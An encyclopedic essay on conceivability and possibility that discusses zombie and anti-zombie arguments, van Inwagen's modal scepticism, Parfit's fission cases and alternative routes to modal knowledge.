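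An anti-zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person, in a world that contains everything physical in ours and nothing else, and it is conscious just as the person is. If physicalists are right, we are anti-zombies. An anti-zombie's experiences must be physical, because its world contains nothing nonphysical for its brain to produce by a law of nature.

| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
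|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zombies are conceivable | Anti-zombies are conceivable |
| 2 | If zombies are conceivable, they are possible | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible |
| 3 | If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical |
| 4 | Consciousness is not physical | Consciousness is physical |

Line 3 of the anti-zombie argument holds because, if an anti-zombie world is possible, its physical facts metaphysically necessitate consciousness, and our world has the same physical facts. Frankish also points out that only one possible world contains exactly our physical facts and nothing else. If its inhabitants are conscious, they are anti-zombies, and if they are not, they are zombies. The anti-zombie argument requires that they are conscious and the zombie argument requires that they are not, so the two arguments cannot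 both be sound.

A dualist who thinks the mind moves the body may object that a purely physical copy of our world would develop differently from ours. Frankish answers that we can restate the zombie and anti-zombie arguments for a world much like ours in which every physical event has a physical cause, and that the two arguments would cancel each other out there.

Defenders of the zombie argument accept line 2, so they must hold that anti-zombies are inconceivable. They could argue that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, so anti-zombies are impossible and, by the principle, inconceivable. But Frankish notes that a physicalist can reason in the same way from the conceivability of anti-zombies to the inconceivability of zombies. Defenders could instead appeal to a separate a priori argument against physicalism, but if that argument worked, the zombie argument would be unnecessary.

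Chalmers also supports the conceivability of zombies with his argument that physics describes only structure and change. If that argument works, zombies have a kind of support that anti-zombies lack. But many physicalists accept that experience can't be deduced from physics and still see no contradiction in anti-zombies, and they will take this as evidence that CP− is false. If we set Russellian monism aside, CP− implies that an ideal reasoner who knew the physical facts could refute either physicalism or dualism without further evidence. Chalmers accepts this consequence, but anyone who finds both views coherent has a reason to reject CP−.

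It is less clear that anti-zombies threaten CP+. People often find it hard to imagine how a pain could just be a state of the brain. Frankish replies that this difficulty is irrelevant, since it is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but both are conceivable. However, we know how to fill in the Reagan story, with disguises, secret flights and a lot of luck. For anti-zombies, Frankish offers a sketch in which our concepts of experience refer to brain states because those states cause us to use them. He admits that we do not yet know whether the sketch is coherent. He adds that we do not know it is incoherent either, which is a claim about negative conceivability.

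Imagining zombies may raise the same difficulty. To imagine a zombie, you have to imagine a working brain and be sure that what you have imagined does not already include experience. If you cannot tell whether brain activity amounts to experience, you cannot tell whether the situation you imagined includes experience. Someone who makes this criticism of anti-zombies should therefore explain why it doesn't apply to zombies.

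### Brown's shombies and zoombies

The philosopher Richard Brown calls his version of the anti-zombie a "shombie". Brown, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, presents the argument in Chalmers's own framework. Let PT be the statement that all our physical truths hold and that there is nothing else, and let Q be a truth such as "someone is conscious". Brown argues:

1. "PT and Q" is conceivable.
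2. If so, some possible world verifies it.
3. If some possible world verifies it, some possible world satisfies it.
4. If some possible world satisfies it, dualism is false.

His target is the dualist's claim that, necessarily, a world with consciousness contains something besides our physics. A single shombie world would refute this.

Someone might object that the words "there is nothing else" conceal a claim about all possible worlds, as they would if they meant that every truth follows *necessarily* from physics. Brown proposes reading them as the claim that everything in the shombie world is identical to something physical, which concerns only what that world contains. The necessity then follows from the proof that identical things are necessarily identical. If an experience is identical to a physical property in the shombie world, it is identical to that property in every world where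 it exists. Conceiving of the shombie world therefore does not require conceiving of a necessity. If Brown is right, the shombie argument still works when the principle is limited to claims about what a world contains.

Brown relies only on ideal negative conceivability. He thinks we could find out without contradiction that consciousness is physical, even if we cannot see how it could be, although he hopes someone will give a fuller account. His argument is therefore aimed at the wider principle, CP−. In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown accepts that zombies and shombies both seem conceivable, but he stresses that only one can be ideally conceivable and that we cannot tell which a priori. He suspects that our verdicts reveal the theories we already hold.

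He also imagined "zoombies", which are like us in all *non-physical* respects but lack consciousness. If they are possible, it seems that consciousness is not non-physical. This parody is much weaker, because dualists count consciousness as non-physical, so to them zoombies would have to both have consciousness and lack it. The idea of a zombie isn't obviously contradictory in this way, because we can describe a person physically without mentioning consciousness, and even a physicalist can ask whether consciousness follows from that description.

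Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, argues that the shombie case is not neutral either. If shombies are ideally conceivable and the principle holds, zombies are not ideally conceivable, so an ideal reasoner could deduce every experience from physics. Cortesi thinks this makes sense only if each experience is nothing more than something physical. But he also finds it highly plausible that thinking about a pain in terms of how it feels lets you grasp what it essentially is, since a state that feels excruciating could not fail to be pain. It would follow that people can know the nature of some of their physical states just by being in them. Most physicalists would reject this, because it takes more than feeling a pain to make discoveries about the nervous system.

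This challenges physicalists who call zombies inconceivable, but it relies on the claim that the feeling reveals *everything* essential to a pain. A physicalist can accept that it reveals something essential, but not everything. It might then be possible to deduce the feeling from the physical facts, but not the physical facts from the feeling. Similarly, someone who knows the position of every brick in a wall can work out whether the wall is straight, but can't work out where each brick is just from knowing that the wall is straight.

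### Conceiving that the principle is false

Mizrahi and Morrow, in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, apply CP+ to itself, since it is also a claim about every possible world. Their first argument is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that CP+ is true.
2. It is ideally and positively conceivable that CP+ is false.
3. So it is possible that CP+ is false.
4. By S5, it is necessarily possible that CP+ is false. So conceivability does not guarantee possibility.
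5. But line 1 implies that it does, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on line 2. Mizrahi and Morrow ask us to imagine intelligent beings who all consistently make the same mistakes about certain questions, such as whether an object could have been made of a different substance. Ideal reflection does not correct these mistakes. The beings can conceive of impossible things, so CP+ would be false in their world.

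A defender could say that these beings only seem to conceive of impossible things. Mizrahi and Morrow reply that this makes the principle trivial, because nothing would then count as conceived unless it was possible. But Chalmers's standard for ideal reasoning does not refer to whether the thing conceived is possible, so if the beings make errors in reasoning, their judgements fail his standard because of those errors.

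The example also seems to involve the wrong kind of conceivability to be a counterexample to CP+. The beings are wrong about what an object *might have been* made of, whereas CP+ is about what could turn out to be *actually* true.

Mizrahi and Morrow's second argument is inspired by the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. They describe a perfect, all-powerful deity who controls every event, whose attributes are all necessary, and whose actions follow necessarily from those attributes. Everything in this deity's world would happen necessarily, so no other world would be possible relative to that world. Yet its inhabitants could conceive of things going differently, so CP+ would be false there, and necessarily false. In S5, whatever is possibly necessarily false is false. So if such a deity is possible, CP+ is false.

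Mizrahi and Morrow add that an *impossible* deity would also cause trouble. As far as they can tell, its description contains no contradiction, so it could be ruled out only by a "brute metaphysical law", a basic fact about what is possible that reasoning could not reveal.

Mizrahi and Morrow's use of S5 needs some care, because a world with different planets in the morning and evening sky verifies "Necessarily, Hesperus is not Phosphorus", but it doesn't follow that Hesperus actually is not Phosphorus. They seem right to answer that this happens because the two names are rigid designators, and that their principle contains none.

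The deity raises a bigger problem, because in S5, if its world is possible, that world is the only possible one. If so, you could not have got up later this morning, and John could not have kept a canary. This is a good reason to think the deity impossible, and it requires no brute law. If things could have gone differently, then in S5 this is true at every world, so no world is the only possible one. Someone who can know by reasoning that things could have gone differently can therefore also rule out the deity by reasoning.

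Mizrahi and Morrow compare the imagination to a telescope, and they reply to the objection about claims concerning all worlds by saying that they point it at one deity in one world. But their argument requires imagining that this deity could not have acted otherwise, and we can imagine a being controlling every event without imagining that. This argument, like the one about a necessary God, is therefore more of a threat to CP− than to CP+.

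### Conceiving as evidence

Someone could respond to all these arguments by giving up the claim that conceivability guarantees possibility and treating it only as evidence, as Yablo does. Contradictory pairs do not refute this view. When two witnesses give evidence for incompatible claims, at least one of them is mistaken, but it doesn't follow that testimony is worthless.

Mizrahi and Morrow think this position is unstable. They argue that if there were no brute metaphysical laws, only a contradiction could make something impossible, and ideal conceivability would then guarantee possibility. So anyone who thinks conceivability is merely evidence of possibility must believe in brute laws. But we can't know how many there are, or whether they rule out most of what we can conceive, so we couldn't say how likely an argument from conceivability is to succeed.

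This is a fair challenge to someone who says that even *ideal* conceivability is fallible evidence. It does not apply to Yablo's view, which is about how actual people conceive of things. Frege failed to notice a contradiction in his axioms, and medieval thinkers did not know that dolphins were mammals. Mistakes like these make ordinary conceiving fallible whether or not there are brute laws.

On Yablo's view, the comparison with anti-zombies weakens the zombie argument without refuting it. Someone who can imagine zombies but not purely physical beings with experiences still has some evidence against physicalism. Someone who finds both equally easy to imagine has no evidence from conceivability for either side.

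## Doubts about far-fetched cases

Yablo compares conceiving with seeing, and the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen uses a similar comparison in *Modal Epistemology* (1998) to reach a sceptical conclusion. We judge distance by eye well at close range but badly at long range, and people once looked at the sun and moon and confidently misjudged how far away they were. Van Inwagen thinks philosophers also confidently misjudge possibilities that are remote from everyday life.

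### Near and distant possibilities

Van Inwagen has no doubt that his table could have been two feet to the left of where it was, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He also thinks we know that there couldn't be liquid wine bottles. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"*, he even accepts some possibilities that matter to philosophers, such as Gettier's cases.

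He denies that we can know whether there could be a perfect being, whether he could have existed without anything material existing, or whether there could be a transparent sheet of solid iron three inches thick. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that he makes an exception for divine revelation, since God could tell someone that a perfect being is possible.

Van Inwagen has three explanations for why philosophers feel sure about strange possibilities. The first is that, like people judging the sky by eye, they trust an ability beyond the range where it works. The second is that they treat the lack of a contradiction as proof of possibility. A map may correctly label some islands "uninhabitable" without being meant to label every such island, so an island without the label may still be uninhabitable. Likewise, although a contradiction shows that a story is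 impossible, a story without one may be impossible too. The third is that philosophers hear their colleagues make confident claims about strange possibilities, and nobody objects.

*Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) traces this scepticism partly to Seddon's 1972 paper "Logical Possibility", which van Inwagen often cites.

### Transparent iron and purple cows

On Yablo's test, you conceive of something if you can imagine a world that you take to make it true. Van Inwagen argues that philosophers rarely do this for remote possibilities. Suppose you imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass. The ceremony would look the same if the scientist were a fraud or the event were a joke, so these details do not determine whether the world you imagined contains transparent iron.

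Real iron is opaque because some of its electrons move freely and absorb or reflect visible light. A complete story about transparent iron would have to describe electrons that behave differently in a substance that is still iron. Van Inwagen says this would take as much detail as physicists need to explain superconductivity.

He makes the same point about a naturally purple cow. Philosophers confidently say there could be one, but they haven't asked whether any purple pigment is chemically suitable, or whether DNA could contain the instructions for making the pigment and putting it in the cow's coat and still be cow DNA.

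*Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, a Finnish article, quotes van Inwagen's concession that we might vary physical constants, such as Planck's constant, when we try to imagine transparent iron. We would then no longer be limited to our own physics, but we would have to work out how everything else would behave under the new constants and whether the result would still be iron.

The zombie story avoids part of van Inwagen's demand, because a zombie's body obeys the physics we already have. But it is hard to supply a detail that would show that the body has no experience. If we simply stipulate that it has none, van Inwagen can reply that we could just as well stipulate that the glassy object at the ceremony is iron.

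### Does the doubt spread to ordinary cases?

Heimir Geirsson objects that van Inwagen's standard would rule out ordinary knowledge. Dohrn's *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* discusses two of Geirsson's examples. We know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, although we can't say how American history would have continued or whether his widow would still have married Aristotle Onassis. We also know that there could be a record player with no background noise, although most of us couldn't describe the technology. Even when people picture the table two feet to the left, they don't imagine its molecular structure.

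Geirsson concludes that imagining something always gives us some reason to think it possible, and that the reason grows stronger as we imagine it in more detail. This seems too strong because, as Dohrn points out, you can imagine receiving a medal for disproving Goldbach's conjecture without gaining any reason to think the conjecture could be false.

Visser (2019), in *The Limits of Modal Knowledge*, agrees that the doubt extends to ordinary cases and accepts that we don't know the table could have been elsewhere. For it to have been elsewhere, someone would have had to move it. That person would have had to be somewhere else beforehand, and so on back through the history of the universe. Visser sees no independent way to show that Spinoza was wrong to think that nothing could have been otherwise.

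This consequence is hard to accept. We blame a driver for an accident because the driver could have braked, and on Visser's view we would never know that. It also seems wrong to require an alternative history of the universe before we can know anything about a table. Still, Visser has found a weak point in van Inwagen's position, since van Inwagen admits that he can't explain how we know about the table. If he may claim this knowledge without explaining it, other philosophers can ask why they may not do the same for their own examples.

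Vallicella, in *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, suggests that we know the table could have been elsewhere because we have moved similar furniture and know that we are able to. He then objects that an ability we didn't use is itself an unrealised possibility, so the suggestion assumes what it is meant to explain. That is a good objection to an account of what possibility *is*, but having moved furniture may still be how we *know* that the table could have been moved.

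In *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, Peter Hawke (2011) develops this idea on van Inwagen's behalf and calls his account the "safe explanation" theory. An imagined situation supports a claim of possibility only if the claim follows from other claims about the situation, each of which is less controversial. Those claims are uncontroversial because they resemble known facts. The table case passes this test because people often move tables into empty spaces, but transparent iron fails because nothing we know of is similar enough.

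Dohrn objects that individually uncontroversial claims may be controversial in combination. For example, any one of the Grim Reapers could do what it is set to do, but they can't all do so. Hawke therefore needs the combination to be uncontroversial. But the combination implies the disputed claim, so anyone who doubts that claim should doubt the combination.

Hawke also argues, in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?* (2016), that scepticism about remote possibilities helps answer Hume's problem of induction. Suppose someone has seen many emeralds, all green, and has no other relevant evidence. The problem is to explain why this person may expect the next emerald to be green, when nature could stop following its past patterns. Hawke replies that the person has good reason to think green emeralds are possible and no good reason to think yellow ones are. In his view, what we should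 believe depends only on the possibilities we have reason to accept, so the person may believe that the next emerald will be green.

Hardly anyone is in this position, though. Most people know that other gems, such as sapphires, come in several colours, which gives them reason to think emeralds might too. Yet they don't seem less entitled to expect the next emerald to be green.

Dohrn's own reply to van Inwagen uses a distinction of Yablo's. You can imagine a tiger that has some definite number of stripes without imagining any particular number. Similarly, you can imagine that a detail is settled without specifying it. Dohrn adds that we may do this if the imagined situation is similar enough to the actual world. We can ignore the table's molecules, since they never interfered when we moved other tables, and Kennedy's medical details, since most people of his time died of natural causes.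 The purple cow is a harder case, but mandrills, which are monkeys with skin colours from red to blue, show that mammals can evolve skin that is at least close to purple. This makes a purple cow somewhat more credible, though Dohrn doesn't claim that it settles the question.

Dohrn also answers the analogy with eyesight. We can tell when we are badly placed to see something, so nobody would try to judge the size of the sun by looking at it. Dohrn thinks we can likewise usually tell when a comparison is too weak to rely on. But in van Inwagen's example, people confidently misjudged the sky. They learned better from astronomy, and there is no equally clear way to correct a mistake about disembodied minds.

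Van Inwagen requires us to imagine a whole world because he thinks that whatever is possible is true in some complete possible world. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that this assumption is far from obvious. We know that events happen at some time or other, but it takes difficult theorising to decide whether time consists of indivisible instants. It may likewise be an open question whether possibilities divide into complete worlds. Even if they do, we might learn which worlds there are from what is possible, rather than the other way round.

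They think van Inwagen is partly right, but for a different reason. When we imagine a change, we hold fixed whatever the change doesn't affect. If you imagine drinking one more cup of coffee today, nearly everything you know stays true. A universe containing only two metal spheres is much stranger, but we can still apply our laws of nature to it. If we imagine matter that divides endlessly into smaller parts, we hardly know which laws to apply, so it is difficult to check whether the story is coherent.

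On this account, a possibility's distance from everyday life matters less than its distance from the actual world. Quantum mechanics, for example, describes many unrealised states that have nothing to do with everyday life but that physicists know are possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that it is hard to know whether van Inwagen's examples are possible, but that he hasn't shown that we can't know. This seems right, though a philosopher who relies on such a case still has to supply the missing detail.

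### Splitting a person in two

Philosophers who ask what makes someone the same person over time rely heavily on strange cases. The best known are in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In one, a machine on Earth records the state of all your cells and destroys your body. A machine on Mars then uses the record to build an exact copy of your body out of new matter. The person who steps out remembers your life and thinks they are you. In a second version, the machine on Earth leaves you alive but damages your heart. You can talk to your replica on Mars, but you know you will die within days.

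Parfit's most important case is fission. A surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. Parfit argues roughly as follows:

1. If the surgeon had transplanted only one half and destroyed the other, you would have survived, since people have survived the loss of half their brain.
2. When both transplants succeed, you are related to each patient just as you would have been to the only one.
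3. You can't be both patients, because they are two people, and there is no reason why you should be one and not the other. So you are neither.
4. But your relation to each patient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. So what matters in survival is not identity.

Parfit separated cases that are "deeply impossible", because they break the laws of nature, from those that are "merely technically impossible". Fission seems to belong to the second group. Surgeons can't reconnect the nerves, but its strangest part, one stream of consciousness becoming two, may already have happened in patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. Parfit added that even a deeply impossible case can be useful, depending on what we want to show. Einstein, for example, asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light.

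Whether the replica case is deeply or only technically impossible depends on how exact the replica has to be. Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that makes a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state and leaves the original unchanged. If the replica has to match your exact quantum state, the version where you survive on Earth is deeply impossible. If it only has to match you cell by cell, the obstacle may be merely technical.

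In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes attacked the use of far-fetched cases about persons. She argued that in a good thought experiment one thing changes and we know what stays the same, whereas stories about persons leave the background unclear. If people split like amoebas, she asks, how often would it happen, could anyone predict or prevent it, and what would become of marriage, or of universities whose members kept doubling? Our concept of a person developed in a world where nobody splits, and she thinks that without that background we no longer know what we would say.

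This objection is strong against imagined worlds where everyone splits, but weaker against Parfit's case, in which one patient has an unusual operation in a society like ours. We would have new questions about the patient's marriage and property, but we understand the situation well enough to ask them.

In *Personal Identity and Thought-Experiments* (2002), Tamar Szabó Gendler makes a related argument about what Parfit's case can prove. She allows that it might be reasonable for you to care about both patients as you care about your own future, although you are neither of them. But she denies it follows that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. Similarly, an unqualified person might give advice as good as your doctor's and deserve equal trust, but your doctor's qualifications could still be why you trust her. Gendler thinks our judgements are likely to go wrong when a story separates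 features that always go together in real life and that shaped the concept we are testing.

Parfit can answer that fission differs from ordinary survival only because a second patient also wakes up, and it is hard to see how that patient's absence could be what makes ordinary survival worth having. But Gendler is right that the fission case alone doesn't show what justifies our concern in ordinary life. Parfit also needs the principle that whatever is missing from the fission case contributes nothing to that justification in other cases.

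There is also direct evidence that verdicts about such cases are unstable. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams told nearly the same story in two ways. In the first, two people's memories and characters are exchanged between their bodies, and most readers think that the people have swapped bodies. In the second, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, after your memories have been replaced with somebody else's. Most readers think they should still be afraid, which suggests that they would stay in their own bodies.

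### Unreliable verdicts

Edouard Machery generalises this worry in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that our judgements about many philosophical cases are unreliable because the cases are unusual, separate things that normally go together, and contain vivid but irrelevant details. He cites experiments in which verdicts vary with people's backgrounds or with how researchers present a case. He concludes that philosophers should mostly stop judging theories by such cases. Since he sees no better way to learn what is metaphysically necessary, he thinks they should also suspend judgement about many claims of metaphysical necessity.

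One of these experiments used a story about Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his brain that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, although he is unaware of the device. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge.

Timothy Williamson reaches a milder conclusion in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). He thinks that some of our verdicts on cases are errors produced by heuristics, which are quick ways of answering questions that work well enough in normal conditions but sometimes fail. Philosophers who adjust their theories to fit every verdict therefore make a mistake that statisticians call overfitting. If some measurements are faulty, a complicated curve that passes through all of them will predict new ones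 worse than a simple line that misses a few.

Neither argument does much to undermine the verdict on the stopped clock. The situation is not strange, and many similar cases support the same conclusion. *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), which Machery himself co-wrote, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly shared Gettier's verdict. Jennifer Wright found in 2010 that the order in which people saw cases affected their verdicts on unclear ones, such as Mr Truetemp, but not on clear ones, about which they were more confident.

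Machery's list fits the zombie much better. A zombie is unlike anything we meet, it separates behaviour from consciousness, and, as Fischer and Sytsma's study suggests, its name may affect people's answers. But a defender who can give a reason for the verdict is not relying on a quick reaction. To reject Chalmers's argument about structure and change, for example, a critic would have to find a fault in the argument itself. Similarly, readers who see both of Williams's stories about persons have a reason to look for an argument instead of trusting either reaction.

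### Other ways to know what is possible

If imagining a case is unreliable, there may be other routes to the same knowledge. Williamson's route goes through counterfactuals, which we evaluate every day. With ⊥ standing for a contradiction, he holds that:

◇A is equivalent to ¬(A □→ ⊥)

A claim is impossible if and only if a contradiction would be true if the claim were true, and it is possible otherwise. If a claim A is impossible, then on the standard account anything would be true if A were, including a contradiction. Conversely, suppose that a contradiction would be true if A were. If A were possible, the contradiction would be possible too. Contradictions are not possible, so A is impossible.

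*Modal Knowledge and Counterfactual Knowledge* (Roca-Royes 2011) illustrates the method with a rock that rolls down a slope into a bush. To decide whether the rock would have reached the lake below if the bush had not been there, you imagine the slope without the bush, keep the rest of the scene the same, and use your sense of how rocks move. To decide whether the bush could have been absent, you develop the same story and check whether it leads to a contradiction.

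The example of gold shows the limits of this method. If we suppose that gold had atomic number 78, and drop our belief that it has 79 protons to keep the story consistent, no contradiction follows, so by this method such gold is possible. Williamson therefore says that we must hold "constitutive facts" fixed, including gold's atomic number. Roca-Royes replies that we then need to know which facts are constitutive, and that we don't learn this from ordinary counterfactuals, because they never require us to suppose such facts false. The same difficulty arises for zombies. Physicalists think that the link between brains and consciousness is constitutive and dualists deny it, so they will develop the story differently.

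Roca-Royes has also proposed, as Dohrn describes, that we can learn what is possible for one thing from what is true of similar things. John is human and bald, and Jack is human, so Jack could be bald too. This explains simply how we know what is possible for tables and cups, but it covers fewer cases than imagination does. We can use it to learn that Gandhi could have been born a day earlier, when the embryo already existed, but not that he could have been born a year earlier. It also gives us no reason to think zombies are possible, since we know of no one with a working brain like ours who behaves as we do and has no experience. It does not show that zombies are impossible either, because everything we have observed was subject to our laws of nature.

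A third route starts from essences. E. J. Lowe and Bob Hale held that we can grasp what a thing is and so learn what must be true of it. Hale thought that we learn what is necessary first and then count whatever is consistent with it as possible. Reasoning is enough in some cases, such as what a square is, but in others, such as what gold is, we need science together with general principles about essences.

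Pättiniemi, Koskinen and Hirvonen, in *Epistemology of Modality*, object that this only moves the problem, because philosophers agree even less about essences than about what is necessary. They add that we can often do without essences. Lowe denied that being a slice through a cone is part of an ellipse's essence, since there could be ellipses without cones. Yet a mathematician can work out all the necessary properties of an ellipse by defining it as a slice through a cone.

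The main difficulty with zombies is that our knowledge of essences may be incomplete. If we know only part of what consciousness is, a zombie may be consistent with that part but conflict with the rest. Inferring that zombies are possible would then be like inferring from van Inwagen's map that an unlabelled island is habitable.

Pättiniemi and colleagues prefer to ask what is possible relative to a stated system, such as a theory or a scientific model. For example, scientists can use a climate model to work out which future climates are possible if emissions fall. This approach suits science and everyday planning, where people can test the system against evidence. But zombies are possible relative to the laws of physics taken alone and impossible relative to physicalism. Someone who wants to know whether there could really have been zombies must therefore first find out which system is true.
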